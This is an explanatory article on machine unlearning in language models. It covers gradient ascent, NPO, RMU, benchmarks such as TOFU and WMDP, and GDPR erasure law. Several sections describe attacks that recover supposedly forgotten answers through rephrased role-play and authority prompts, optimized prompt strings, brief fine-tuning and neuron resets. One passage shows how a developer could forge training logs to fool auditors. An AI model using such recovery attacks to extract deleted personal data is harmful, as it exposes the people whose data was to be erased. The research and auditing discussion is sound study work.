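In their tests with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, they removed a random 10% of the training pictures from an image classifier with about 20,000 parameters. The noise cut the classifier's accuracy almost to zero, but accuracy recovered quickly, reaching 40% after 10 passes through the data and 50% after 23. Retraining from scratch took 18 and 30 passes. With a larger network, they unlearned only the last few layers and left the part trained on public pictures unchanged. This saved about 10% on one dataset and two passes out of 34 on another.

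These networks are far smaller than a language model, and Koloskova and colleagues acknowledge that their method becomes harder to use as the number of parameters grows. If each parameter receives the same amount of noise, the total size of the noise grows with the square root of the number of parameters. It would be about 630 times as large in a model with 8 billion parameters as in one with 20,000.

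Training with differential privacy from the start requires no extra unlearning step, but its guarantee weakens as the forget set grows, so protecting a large forget set takes far more noise. On a dataset of pictures in 100 categories, the differentially private classifier never exceeded 20% accuracy, even with a much weaker guarantee of ε = 50, while the noisy method reached 60%.

### Training in reverse

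Researchers working on language models mostly took a different route. Between 2022 and 2024 they developed methods that start from a finished model and adjust it for a short time, without a proof. Most of these methods minimise a sum of the form

L = L_forget + λ L_retain,

where L_forget rewards the model for losing the forget set, L_retain penalises it for getting worse at other things, and λ sets the balance between them.

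The simplest is gradient ascent, which Jang and others applied to language models in 2022. It trains the model on the forget set with the sign reversed, so that each update makes the text less probable. If y is an answer in the forget set and x the prompt before it, gradient ascent minimises

L_GA = E[log π_θ(y | x)].

Here π_θ(y | x) is the probability that a model with parameters θ gives to the answer, and E is the average over the forget set. The basic method requires only the model and the forget set, and it can finish in a few passes through that set.

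Gradient ascent doesn't reverse the original training steps, because it starts from the final parameters rather than those the model had when it was first trained on the data. It also has no natural stopping point, because the logarithm of a probability can fall without limit, so the updates continue until the model produces nonsense. Lizzo and Heck call the method notoriously unstable at scale.

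Gradient ascent also penalises every token alike. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, give the example of the sentence "The author of Watermelon on the Moon was born in 1988". Only a few of these words are specific to the book, but gradient ascent also makes "The author of" and "was born in" less probable, which damages the model's ability to write about other authors. To limit such damage, developers usually add a retain loss, which either continues normal training on other text or penalises the model for departing from its original predictions on that text.

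Negative preference optimisation (NPO), from 2024, slows the collapse. It adapts a technique for teaching a model which of two answers people prefer, but uses only the unwanted answer. Its loss is

L_NPO = −(2/β) E[log σ(−β log(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)))],

where π_ref is the probability under the original model, β is a positive number that the developer chooses, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). If r is the ratio of the answer's new probability to its original one, the loss for that answer simplifies to (2/β) log(1 + r^β). This approaches zero as the answer becomes improbable, so there is less and less to gain from pushing further.

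At the start r is 1, and NPO's updates are as strong as gradient ascent's. If β is 1, their strength falls to about 2% of its initial value by the time the answer is a hundred times less probable. If β is close to zero, the updates hardly weaken, so NPO behaves almost like gradient ascent. A simpler version, SimNPO, leaves out π_ref.

Xu and colleagues report that, on TOFU with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, NPO balanced forgetting and general ability better than gradient ascent did. Increasing the weight of the retain loss improved both at first, but further increases made the model forget less.

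Researchers tried other methods in the same years. In the task vector method, a developer trains a copy of the model on the unwanted material, then subtracts a multiple of the resulting parameter change from the original model. In 2023, Eldan and Russinovich tried to make a model forget Harry Potter by replacing expressions specific to the books with generic ones and training the model on the resulting predictions. Both methods change the model's parameters, but neither includes a comparison with a retrained model.

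### Scrambling, refusing and filtering

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), also from 2024, changes what happens inside the model when it reads about a chosen topic. The developer picks a layer and a random direction u of length 1, and then trains the model to minimise

L_RMU = E_F[‖h_θ(x) − cu‖²] + α E_R[‖h_θ(x) − h_ref(x)‖²].

Here h_θ(x) is the layer's internal values when the model reads text x, h_ref(x) is the corresponding values in the original model, and ‖·‖² is squared distance. E_F averages over text on the unwanted topic, and E_R averages over other text. The first term pushes the internal values for the unwanted topic towards the fixed vector cu, where c sets its length, so the later layers receive a meaningless signal. The second term, with weight α, keeps the values for other text where they were.

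According to Xu and colleagues, RMU lowered the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, an open model, on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity, while largely preserving its general knowledge. How much general knowledge remains depends on what the retain text covers. Ren and colleagues classify RMU as suppression, based on its intention, because it aims to disrupt the model's use of its knowledge.

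They put the following methods in the same class.

| Method | What the developer does | A cost or drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Trains the model to answer questions about the forget set with "I don't know" or a similar reply | The model needs another round of training for new requests |
| Training on wrong answers | Trains the model to give plausible false answers | The model may mislead its users |
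| In-context unlearning | Adds examples with altered labels to each prompt | The effect lasts only while the examples are in the prompt |
| Retrieval filter | Stores the forget set in a searchable database and adds a confidentiality instruction when a prompt matches it | The developer has to keep a copy of what it is supposed to forget |
| Subtracting predictions | Trains an assistant model on the forget set and subtracts its scores for each token from the main model's | A second model has to run alongside the first |
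| Rewriting answers | Has several model calls draft, redact, score and rewrite each answer | Each answer takes much more computation |

The last four do not change the model's parameters, so they cannot remove anything from those parameters, but they have practical advantages. A retrieval filter can handle new requests without training and does little harm to the model's other abilities, which is probably why it suits a service that constantly receives requests. Small add-on modules fall in between. The developer trains the module but freezes the original parameters, so anyone who detaches the module recovers the original model.

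Gradient ascent, NPO and task vectors are harder to classify. They were designed to remove the data's influence, but Ren and colleagues conclude that gradient ascent and its variants suppress it in practice. They describe an experiment on TOFU that compared how a model represents three groups of fictional authors: those it should forget, those it should retain and those it had never seen. The representations were expected to be similar because the same process generated all three groups. After unlearning, the retained and never-seen authors were still close together, but the forgotten ones formed a separate cluster. When a question about a forgotten author appeared next to an ordinary question, the model often failed on both.

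A model that had never trained on the forgotten authors would have no reason to treat them differently from other unfamiliar authors. Any difference is therefore good evidence that gradient ascent taught the model to recognise the forget set and behave badly when it appears. This does not rule out that the method removed some of the data's influence, and the evidence comes from small sets of recently learned facts. Still, attackers can often recover the supposedly forgotten content, and there is no theoretical reason to think the influence has gone.

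More recent methods are more selective. PISCES, which Xu and colleagues review, looks for directions in the parameters that correspond to a concept and edits only those. It did less damage to related knowledge than competing methods, and further training was less likely to restore the concept. However, it can edit only the directions it finds. Another method, LAU, alternates between searching for internal changes that restore the knowledge and training the model to resist them, which requires more computation.

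The choice between methods also depends on what the developer wants to preserve. In a comparison on TOFU that Xu and colleagues describe, RMU suppressed the forget set more strongly than SimNPO but ranked below it on a combined score for forgetting, privacy and general ability. Gradient ascent with a retain loss did badly on privacy because its behaviour differed noticeably from a retrained model's, but it ranked above both RMU and SimNPO when privacy was excluded.

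### Why the order of training matters

*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He et al., 2025) argues that local unlearning methods, meaning those that use only gradients computed on the forget set, cannot reliably reach the retrained reference. Gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO are local in their basic forms, so the compute they need doesn't grow with the size of the retain set. Adding a retain loss makes them non-local.

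Developers train language models in stages, and two models that go through the same stages in different orders end up with different parameters, even if they give similar answers to most questions. A local unlearning method applies the same rule to both, without using information about their training order. If the rule makes the two models diverge, they cannot both be close to the same retrained model.

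Yu and colleagues prove that this happens in a much simpler setting, linear regression, where a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of its inputs. They assume that:

- the model has more weights than it needs to fit the data, so many different sets of weights fit equally well;
- one model trains on dataset A and then B, and the other on B and then A, both starting from zero;
- a penalty in each stage keeps the weights near their values from the stage before, so that traces of the earlier stage survive;
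- the data comes from continuous distributions, which rules out certain exact coincidences;
- none of the k examples in the forget set is a combination of the others, and the test set has at least k examples;
- both models unlearn by gradient ascent with the same step size.

Gradient ascent on a squared error pushes a prediction away from the correct answer in proportion to how wrong it already is. If one model is slightly further off than the other, each step therefore widens the gap between them. The theorem states that after enough steps t, the average squared difference between the two models' predictions is at least

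C(1 + ρ)^(2t),

where C and ρ are positive constants that depend on the data, the step size and the initial difference between the models. If ρ is 0.1, this bound grows about 117-fold every 25 steps. Eventually the gap is so wide that at least one of the models must be further from the retrained reference than any tolerance chosen in advance.

The theorem is less damaging than the paper's title suggests. Gradient ascent on a squared error will eventually drive even a single model away from any sensible target, so developers stop early, and the theorem does not cover the first few steps. It also compares both models with the same retrained model. A retrained model also depends on the order of its training stages, so it would be fairer to compare each model with one retrained on the remaining stages in the same order.

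Yu and colleagues' experiments deal with the early steps. They trained five open models from the Llama and Qwen families, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, in four stages. These taught the models to follow instructions, recall facts about TOFU's invented authors, solve school mathematics problems and refuse unsafe requests. The first three stages stayed in that order, while the refusal stage came first, second, third or last. They then tried to unlearn the refusal stage, which contained 4,500 examples, with gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO. This gave them 20 trained models and 60 unlearned ones.

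After one pass through the forget set, the amount of forgetting depended heavily on the order of the training stages. Forgetting was measured by the fall in the average log probability of "Sorry, I can not assist you" and 20 similar phrases. With gradient ascent on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this average fell by 14.9 when the refusal stage had come first and by 2.9 when it had come last. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, refusals became slightly more likely after unlearning if the refusal stage had come last.

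Side effects also varied with the order of the training stages. Gradient ascent raised the same Qwen model's accuracy on mathematics problems by about 6 percentage points when the refusal stage had come first, but lowered it by about 23 when it had come third. In the two smaller Llama models, even versions that gave nearly identical predictions before unlearning soon diverged.

In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, forgetting was slowest when the refusal stage came last. Yu and colleagues call this the recency effect. This matters in practice because a developer might expect the most recent material to be the easiest to undo. The order still mattered when they changed the learning rate. Because of the cost, they repeated the experiment with four random seeds only for the smallest Qwen model, so the exact figures for the larger models are less certain than the overall pattern.

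In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues tested whether unlearning one wording of an answer also affects another. They taught a 3-billion-parameter Llama model two wordings of an unsafe answer and one refusal for each of 40 prompts, in all six possible orders, and then unlearned one of the unsafe wordings. In four of the orders, only that wording became less likely. In the two orders where the model had learned that wording first, both unsafe wordings became less likely.

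These experiments are strong evidence that a fixed local method gives different results for models with different training histories. They do not show how far any of the models was from its retrained reference, because Yu and colleagues did not train one. A local method might come close to the retrained reference for one particular history, but its user could not tell this from the method alone.

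Yu and colleagues conclude that, for a model trained in stages, no unlearning method can be local, work without knowledge of the training history and also match the retrained reference. A developer that knows its model's training history might therefore be able to adapt a local method to it, but a company that has downloaded someone else's model usually can't.

The result doesn't apply to methods that use the retain set, although Yu and colleagues expect these to need more retained data as the data becomes more varied. It also doesn't apply to SISA and replay, which change how training works, or to certified methods with more access to the data. For a finished language model trained without such preparations, retraining is still the only dependable way to remove the data's influence, unless someone can make certified methods work on large language models.

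## How can anyone tell whether a model has unlearned?

The usual unlearning methods for language models don't come with a proof that they worked, so researchers have to test the results. Ideally they would compare the unlearned model with the retrained reference, but people turn to unlearning largely because training that reference takes too much compute. Researchers therefore rely on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions and scores. Some benchmarks are designed so that the reference takes little compute to train, and others don't need a reference.

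### What the benchmarks measure

TOFU uses facts that no model has been trained on before, so producing the reference takes far less computation than training a language model from scratch. It contains 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors. A researcher trains an existing model further on all 4,000 pairs, then tries to make it unlearn 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. For the reference, the researcher trains a fresh copy of the existing model on the remaining authors only.

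The main score starts from the truth ratio. For each question, TOFU supplies a paraphrase of the correct answer and several wrong answers of the same form. The truth ratio is

R = (average of P(wrong answer | question)) / P(correct answer | question),

where P is the probability that the model gives to an answer, adjusted for the answer's length. If the correct answer gets 0.6 and the wrong ones get 0.15 on average, R is 0.25. A model that knows nothing about the author should find right and wrong answers about equally likely, so its R should be near 1.

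A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the unlearned model's truth ratios with those of the reference by measuring the largest gap between the two distributions. For example, if 20% of one model's ratios and 45% of the other's are below 0.5, the gap at that point is 25 percentage points. Forget quality is the probability that the largest gap would be at least as large as the one measured if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A value near 1 means that the test found no difference.

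The test can easily miss a difference when there are few questions. The 1% version of TOFU has 40 questions, and at the usual 5% threshold the test detects only gaps of about 13 questions or more, or 33 percentage points. With the 400 questions of the 10% version, it detects gaps of about 10 points or more. The same unlearning method can therefore score worse on a larger forget set just because the test is more sensitive.

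MUSE, another benchmark from 2024, also has a retrained reference but uses it for only some of its scores. To measure privacy, it runs membership inference attacks, which use a model's behaviour to infer whether a text was in its training data. One sign is that the model assigns the text an unusually high probability. MUSE compares how well these attacks work on the unlearned model and on the reference. A difference in either direction is a bad sign, because a method can also make the deleted text so improbable that it stands out. To measure whether the model still reproduces passages or retains their contents, MUSE uses ROUGE-L, which scores how much the wording of two texts overlaps. Yoon and colleagues point out that MUSE treats lower overlap as better without comparing it with the reference's overlap.

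RWKU and WMDP have no retrained reference. RWKU covers knowledge of the real world that models pick up in ordinary training. WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) attributes WMDP's popularity partly to convenience, since the model doesn't have to be taught the material first, but warns that multiple-choice scores may not show what the model writes when it answers freely.

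| Benchmark | What the model should lose | Main sign of success | Retrained reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Facts about invented authors | Truth ratios like the reference's | Yes |
| MUSE | Chosen texts and their contents | Little overlap with the original text, and privacy like the reference's | For privacy |
| RWKU | Real-world knowledge | Failure to answer several kinds of question, including adversarial ones | No |
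| WMDP | Hazardous knowledge | Accuracy near the 25% expected from guessing | No |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that RWKU measures how robustly a method suppresses knowledge and that WMDP measures suppression of a capability. They also find that several later studies used TOFU without its reference model and counted a method as successful if the model stopped giving the right answers.

Benchmarks usually test facts separately, but a model can sometimes infer one fact from others. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) found that much of what a model seemed to have forgotten could be inferred from related facts, even ones it held with low confidence. If those related facts are in the retain set, a model retrained only on that set could make the same inference, so this isn't necessarily a technical failure. A person would still have reason to complain if a chatbot worked out their address from their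 neighbours' posts.

### When refusal scores better than retraining

Suppose a researcher asks three models 100 questions about an author whose data the developer wants to delete.

| Model | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Retrained reference | 15 | 75 | 10 |
| Model trained to refuse | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The retrained reference gets some answers right by guessing, for instance inferring a birthplace from a surname or a native language from a birthplace. If the score is the share of questions the model doesn't answer correctly, the reference gets 85% and the refusing model gets 100%. The benchmark would rank refusal above perfect unlearning, even though the refusing model behaves differently from the reference on at least 90 of the 100 questions.

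Benchmarks usually include questions about other subjects, so a model that refuses everything would lose marks on those, but one that refuses only questions about this author would pass both sets of questions. It might also reveal whose data the developer tried to delete, since anyone could ask about a list of names and see which ones it refuses to discuss.

TOFU's truth ratio is harder to game in this way because it depends on the probabilities the model assigns to answers, whatever it writes. A model trained to say "I don't know" may still give the correct answer a much higher probability than the wrong ones, which would keep its ratio far from the reference model's.

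### Recovering "forgotten" answers

The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) notes that all four benchmarks use prompts fixed in advance. People who want information from a model can word their requests differently. No standard benchmark yet tests a model against an attacker who can inspect its parameters and adapt the attack to the unlearning method.

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an attacker can recover with prompts alone. The team, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on all of TOFU and applied six unlearning methods. Four change the model's parameters: NPO, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO, which trains the model to prefer plausible alternatives to the original answers. The other two, SPUL and ICUL, only add material to the prompt.

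NPO, SimNPO and AltPO scored between 0.919 and 0.999 on forget quality for all three sizes of forget set, while RMU scored between 0.466 and 0.765. Gupta and colleagues then attacked the four methods that change the parameters, using the 40 questions about the two authors in the smallest forget set. A second language model rewrote each question in eight styles, such as role-play, false claims of authority and hypothetical scenarios, and tried again when an attempt failed. A third model, trained on TOFU, scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed. Any score above 0.2 counted as a recovery.

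| Method | Forget quality, two authors | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |

By this measure, unlearning prevented very little. Plain, direct questions succeeded between 77.5% and 82.5% of the time, so the attacks did not need to be elaborate. Multiple-choice questions recovered the least, between 45% and 70%. A method can evidently score nearly perfectly on forget quality while the model still reveals answers, partly because that metric compares probabilities and doesn't measure what the model writes.

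The recovery rates are probably too high. One member of the team checked ten responses by hand, without seeing the automatic scores, and agreed with the automatic decision on seven. Two of the other three were invented answers that the automatic judge had counted as disclosures. In one, which the judge scored 0.739, the model said an author's parents were an architect and a journalist, but in TOFU they are a florist and a game developer. The third was a real disclosure that scored just below the threshold. The paper's main example of a successful attack is also weak evidence, because the model was asked where an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born and could have guessed its answer, Kuwait City, from the name.

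A model that never trained on the two authors could have made the same guess and the same kind of invention. Gupta and colleagues report no attack on such a model, so nobody can tell how much of the 72.8% to 84.3% is real recovery. Still, the same judge scored the model without unlearning at 87.5%, which suggests that the attacked models answered much as they had before unlearning.

Gupta and colleagues also asked the questions in seven other languages, without adversarial wording, and counted only 33 leaks in 1,116 responses. This figure is hard to compare with the others because they identified leaks by word overlap. They counted none in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese, which could mean that the overlap score missed correct answers in another script.

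The sharp decline they describe for the two prompt-based methods should be read differently. SPUL's forget quality fell from 0.266 for 40 questions to about 0.001 for 400 because the test had become more sensitive. By the test's formula, the first score corresponds to a largest gap of 9 questions in 40, or 22.5 percentage points, and the second to a gap of about 14 points, so SPUL's truth ratios were closer to the reference's on the larger forget set.

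### Attacks that teach the answer

If an attack gets a model to give an answer it was meant to have unlearned, either the model still had the information or the attack supplied it. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that common tests often can't show which happened.

One common test is to train the unlearned model briefly on other material and check whether the forgotten knowledge returns. Feng and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on a model whose accuracy on WMDP's biology questions had fallen from 64.4% to 29.9% after unlearning with RMU. Further training on just five examples from the retain set raised it to 62.4%. This looks like strong evidence that the knowledge had remained in the model, provided that the retain set contains no information about the forget set.

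TOFU doesn't always meet that condition. Feng and colleagues wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors and trained Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Its accuracy on the remaining questions improved significantly, although it had never seen those answers. Presumably the invented biographies have enough in common that a model can learn which options sound right. Training an unlearned model on some of the authors may therefore improve its answers about the others without recovering anything.

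Prompts can also carry information. In a related attack, a program searches for a 100-token string that makes the unlearned model answer correctly when the string is placed before a question. The WMDP biology test has about 1,300 questions with four options each, so each answer takes 2 bits to specify. The attack recovered 55% of the answers, which take 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits. Each token comes from a vocabulary of about 32,000 and can hold about 15 bits, so the string can hold about 1,500 bits, in principle enough for all the recovered answers.

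This calculation shows only that the string has enough room to hold answers. To test whether it could carry them in practice, Feng and colleagues overtrained a copy of a small Llama model on the biology test itself and searched for a string that worked well on that copy. The same string raised the accuracy of the original Llama model, which had not been trained on the test, from 39.9% to 53.8%. The search could draw on the answers stored in the overtrained copy. An attack that uses only the unlearned model and a few sample questions has no such source, but the attack they criticise also compares the unlearned model with the model before unlearning, which does contain the answers.

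The format of the test can also change the result. Two common ways to mark a multiple-choice question are to check whether the model picks the right letter and to check whether it assigns the highest probability to the text of the right answer. Further training restored most of the original accuracy when the researchers marked letters, but not when they marked text, particularly after NPO. With the 100-token string, the model was 53.9% accurate when it picked letters, but only 26.3% accurate when it had to write the answer itself.

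Feng and colleagues propose that a test should add as little information as possible to the model and reflect how people will use it. They want researchers to state a limit on how much information an attack may add, and to report leaks for each format separately. They also recommend tests for memorisation, such as the adversarial compression ratio, which divides the length of a text by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it. If 10 tokens are enough to produce a passage of 60, the ratio is 6, and the model must hold much of the passage. A high ratio after unlearning shows that unlearning failed, but a low one is inconclusive.

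Their experiments, which covered only a few methods and academic datasets, show that such errors can happen, not that the errors explain every recovery. Deeb and Roger had already designed a test that avoids much of the problem. They gave an attacker some of the facts a model was supposed to have lost, and checked whether training the model on those facts brought back others that could not be guessed from them. The training recovered 88% of the accuracy the model had before unlearning.

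The most convincing control would be running the same attack on the retrained reference. Suppose the unlearned model answers 60% of the questions correctly after an attack. If the reference answers 25% after the same attack, the attack alone can't explain the other 35 points. If the reference also reaches 60%, both models probably learned the answers from the attack. TOFU makes this control practical, but tests of real-world knowledge usually can't include it.

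### Looking inside the model

Some tests measure a model's internal values or probabilities, so they depend less on prompts. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined publicly available models that other researchers had tried to make forget WMDP's cybersecurity material. They concluded that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge. According to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, 14 of 23 unlearned models still gave the correct answer the highest probability on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. Yet some models scored close to 25%, the score expected from guessing, when they had to choose a letter.

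The same report describes two ways the methods hid answers. Some methods, which produced the lowest test scores, trained the model to scramble its calculations whenever it processed text about cybersecurity. Others, including gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO, left the model able to compute the answer in its middle layers but blocked it near the output. In a few models, the researchers reset several dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning, and some of the suppressed answers became the most probable again.

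Resetting neurons copies parameters from the original model, so it could in principle put information back. Comparing the probabilities of the answers is better evidence because it changes nothing in the model. Two methods, K-FADE and CUT, shifted the model's internal values in a particular direction when it processed cybersecurity questions. When the researchers cancelled that shift, the share of questions on which the correct answer ranked first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%. This increase is also hard to explain as the result of teaching the model the answers.

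*Suppression is not Deletion* describes similar tests on models that write computer code. After researchers applied four unlearning methods meant to remove outdated programming commands, simple classifiers could still use the models' internal values to help tell outdated commands from current ones. A milder form of Feng and colleagues' objection applies here, because these classifiers also need training and may have learned the distinction themselves from information that the models use for something else.

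### Why parameters can't prove deletion

All these tests can show that unlearning failed, but passing them doesn't prove that it succeeded. Inspecting the model's parameters doesn't solve this. Thudi and colleagues showed that training with or without a given example can produce the same parameters.

A dishonest developer could exploit this when an auditor asks for its training records. Suppose it keeps a log of the parameters after each update and the batch of examples behind that update, and an auditor checks the log by repeating the calculations. The developer can forge a log for a model that it never retrained:

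1. It finds every update whose batch contained the example it was supposed to delete.
2. For each one, it draws many other batches from the rest of the data.
3. It calculates the update that each batch would have produced, and picks the batch whose result is closest to the real one.
4. It writes that batch into the log in place of the original.

The example is now missing from the log, but the parameters haven't changed. The auditor has to allow for small errors because different hardware rounds numbers differently, and the forged steps may fall within that allowance. Thudi and colleagues tested this on a small classifier of handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000 pictures, the distance between the parameters produced by the forged and real updates was about 0.000001. Smaller batches gave larger errors. Thudi and colleagues call these results initial, and the attack may not work as well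 on the training log of a large language model.

They also conclude that definitions based on closeness to a retrained model contradict themselves, because a developer could meet them by doing nothing. This is a good objection to a definition that requires only that retraining could have produced the model's parameters. It is weaker against exact unlearning and (ε, δ)-unlearning, which compare probabilities, because ordinary retraining chooses its batches at random and would hardly ever pick a long series that imitates a deleted example. But an auditor who has only one finished model can't check probabilities over many runs. This practical problem affects certified methods too, since their proofs apply only if the developer ran the method.

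Thudi and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the process. They suggest verifiable computation, in which a computer produces a proof that it ran a stated program on stated data. Such proofs usually take far more computation than the program itself, which is a serious obstacle for large models.

Abdullah X demonstrated exact replay on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, which suggests a safeguard that needs fewer resources. If an auditor can repeat a run bit for bit on the same hardware and software, the auditor need not allow for rounding errors, and a forged batch would have to match exactly. A developer could also deposit a digital fingerprint of its data and training plan before training starts, which would stop it from choosing convenient batches afterwards. Even a perfect record would show only that the run left out the listed documents, which may not include every copy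 of Susan's number.

### What each party can check

A data subject such as Susan can usually test only what the chatbot writes. She can ask for her phone number in several ways and on different days. If the chatbot gives the correct number, that is good evidence that the system still has it, since a guess is unlikely to be right. This doesn't show where the number came from, because the chatbot may have found it with a search tool. If the number doesn't appear, she has learned little, since a filter would produce the same result.

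Membership inference wouldn't settle the matter for Susan either. Many attacks need token probabilities, which chatbots seldom show. RC Trust's *When language models remember too much* reports a talk by the computer scientist Ivan Habernal, who explained that these attacks can provide evidence that a book was in the training data but not definitive proof, especially for outsiders. If the developer publishes the model's parameters, Susan or an expert working for her can calculate the probabilities and run stronger tests.

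A regulator that can demand access can check much more. It can ask for the forget set and search the training data for other copies. It can also test the model with and without its filters, and have outside experts attack it. If the developer says it retrained the model, the regulator can have someone rerun the training recorded in randomly chosen parts of the log. The log is more useful if the developer had to commit to its data and training plan in advance. If no log exists, the regulator can find signs of failure but can't confirm deletion.

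The developer can do all of this before anyone complains, and it can run experiments that outsiders can't. For instance, it can train two smaller models, one with the forget set and one without, apply its unlearning method to the first, and attack both in the same way. The result may not carry over to the large model. A developer that built its product on another company's model may not have the original training data, so it can't search that data for copies of Susan's number or retrain without them.

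## What does data protection law require once personal data has trained a model?

In the European Union, people can often demand that a developer erase their personal data from its training text and stop its chatbot from repeating it. Regulators disagree about whether this right also covers the model's parameters. The French regulator thinks it usually does for large language models. It prefers that developers retrain the model, but accepts a robust output filter if retraining would be disproportionate. Under California law, an AI system can contain personal information, but people have a narrower right to deletion than in the EU.

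### When a person can demand erasure

Article 17 of the GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), gives data subjects, the people the data is about, the right to have a controller erase their personal data "without undue delay". The controller is the party that decides why and how to process the data, which for training is normally the developer. Personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, so it includes phone numbers on public web pages as well as medical records.

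The data subject needs a reason that the law recognises. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national data protection authorities, and the EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) lists six grounds:

- the controller no longer needs the data for its original purpose;
- the controller relied on the person's consent, the person has withdrawn it, and no other legal basis applies;
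- the person has successfully objected to the processing, or objects to direct marketing;
- the controller processed the data unlawfully;
- EU or national law obliges the controller to erase the data;
- the controller collected the data from a child, on the basis of consent, while offering an online service.

Even then, the controller can refuse if it needs the data for freedom of expression and information, a legal obligation or public task, public health, or legal claims. It can also refuse if erasure would seriously impair archiving in the public interest, research or statistics. One national authority told the EDPB that in most of the complaints it handled, the controller could lawfully keep the data.

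Developers seldom ask for consent before they train on text from the web. They often rely on a "legitimate interest" instead, as the technology journalist Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Daten-Omnibus*, claiming that their reason for using the data outweighs the interests of the people concerned. Someone who wants their data out of a model will therefore usually start with the right to object in Article 21. The person explains why the processing is a problem in their situation, and the developer must stop unless it can show compelling reasons to continue. If the objection succeeds, the person can demand erasure.

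If Susan objected because a former partner was harassing her and a chatbot was giving out her phone number, the developer would struggle to find a compelling reason to keep the number. A minister who objected to a chatbot stating which office she holds would probably lose, because the public has an interest in knowing who governs it.

If the chatbot gives the wrong number for Susan, she can also use her right to rectification under Article 16 to have it corrected. A controller must respond to any of these requests within a month. It can take two more months for complex or numerous requests if it tells the person about the extension within the first month.

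Authorities can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for violating these rights. The EDPB describes much smaller fines for erasure failures. The Dutch authority fined a company €6,000 for ignoring removal requests, and a Finnish parking company had to pay €70,000, partly for keeping data it no longer needed.

### The training text, the model and the answers

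Susan's number may be in the text the developer collected, in the parameters of the model it trained, and in its chatbot's answers. Erasing it from one of these places doesn't erase it from the others.

The collected text is legally the easiest case because it is an ordinary dataset, but finding Susan's data in it is difficult. The CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), guidance from the French data protection authority, accepts that a developer often cannot tell whose data it holds and need not collect more data just to find out. Susan can help by giving details such as the address of the page with her number. If the developer has passed the dataset on, it must also tell the recipients about the erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

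Deleting Susan's page from the training data protects her only from future models. Deleting the whole dataset can make it harder to remove her data from an existing model, because the developer can no longer retrain it on the same text without her page. The CNIL says that a developer who cannot identify people in its training data need not keep that data merely to answer their requests. This follows from the sensible principle that companies shouldn't store personal data without a reason.

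The law is also fairly clear about a chatbot's answers. When a chatbot gives a user Susan's number, the company that runs it is processing her personal data. If the number came from a database that another company connected to the chatbot, Susan has to send her request to that company.

The GDPR doesn't define "erasure". In *Nowak*, a 2017 case about examination scripts, the Court of Justice of the EU described erasing the scripts as destroying them. The EDPB cites this in its report on a coordinated action in which 32 national authorities examined how controllers handle erasure. A total of 764 controllers answered their questions during 2025, and nine authorities opened or continued formal investigations. The authorities rated overall compliance as "average". None of the seven recurring problems they identified, such as missing procedures and poor training, was specific to AI models, but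 two bear on models indirectly.

One of these was that many controllers anonymised data instead of deleting it. Properly anonymous information falls outside the GDPR, so anonymisation can be enough. But some controllers had only replaced names with codes or masked part of the data, which the EDPB says does not meet the requirements for deletion. Training a model to avoid Susan's name while her number can still be recovered looks more like masking than anonymisation.

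The EDPB accepts that changing a backup may be inadvisable, because it has to remain intact for emergencies. In that case, the controller should keep track of erasure requests and apply them to any system it restores from the backup. The equivalent for a model would be to record the request and leave the data out of the next training run. Unlike a backup, which normally sits unused, a model continues to answer questions, so the comparison supports a delay only if something stops the chatbot from disclosing the data in the meantime.

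### Do a model's parameters contain personal data?

If parameters can't be personal data, the right to erasure doesn't apply to them. Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) defended this view in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (July 2024).

The HmbBfDI's argument starts with tokens, the fragments into which a model splits text. The name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the parameters don't contain the name. They record only that in some contexts "ller" is more likely than "he" to follow "Mü" ("he" would make *Mühe*, German for "effort"). The HmbBfDI considers this a fact about language, not about Mia Müller.

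The authority then compares tokens with things the Court of Justice has treated as personal data, including IP addresses, vehicle identification numbers and examination answers. Each of these points to a particular person or to something about them, and the HmbBfDI argues that neither a token nor the learned relationships between tokens do so. It also rejects a comparison with encryption, because an encrypted file has a key that restores the whole original, and a model has no such key.

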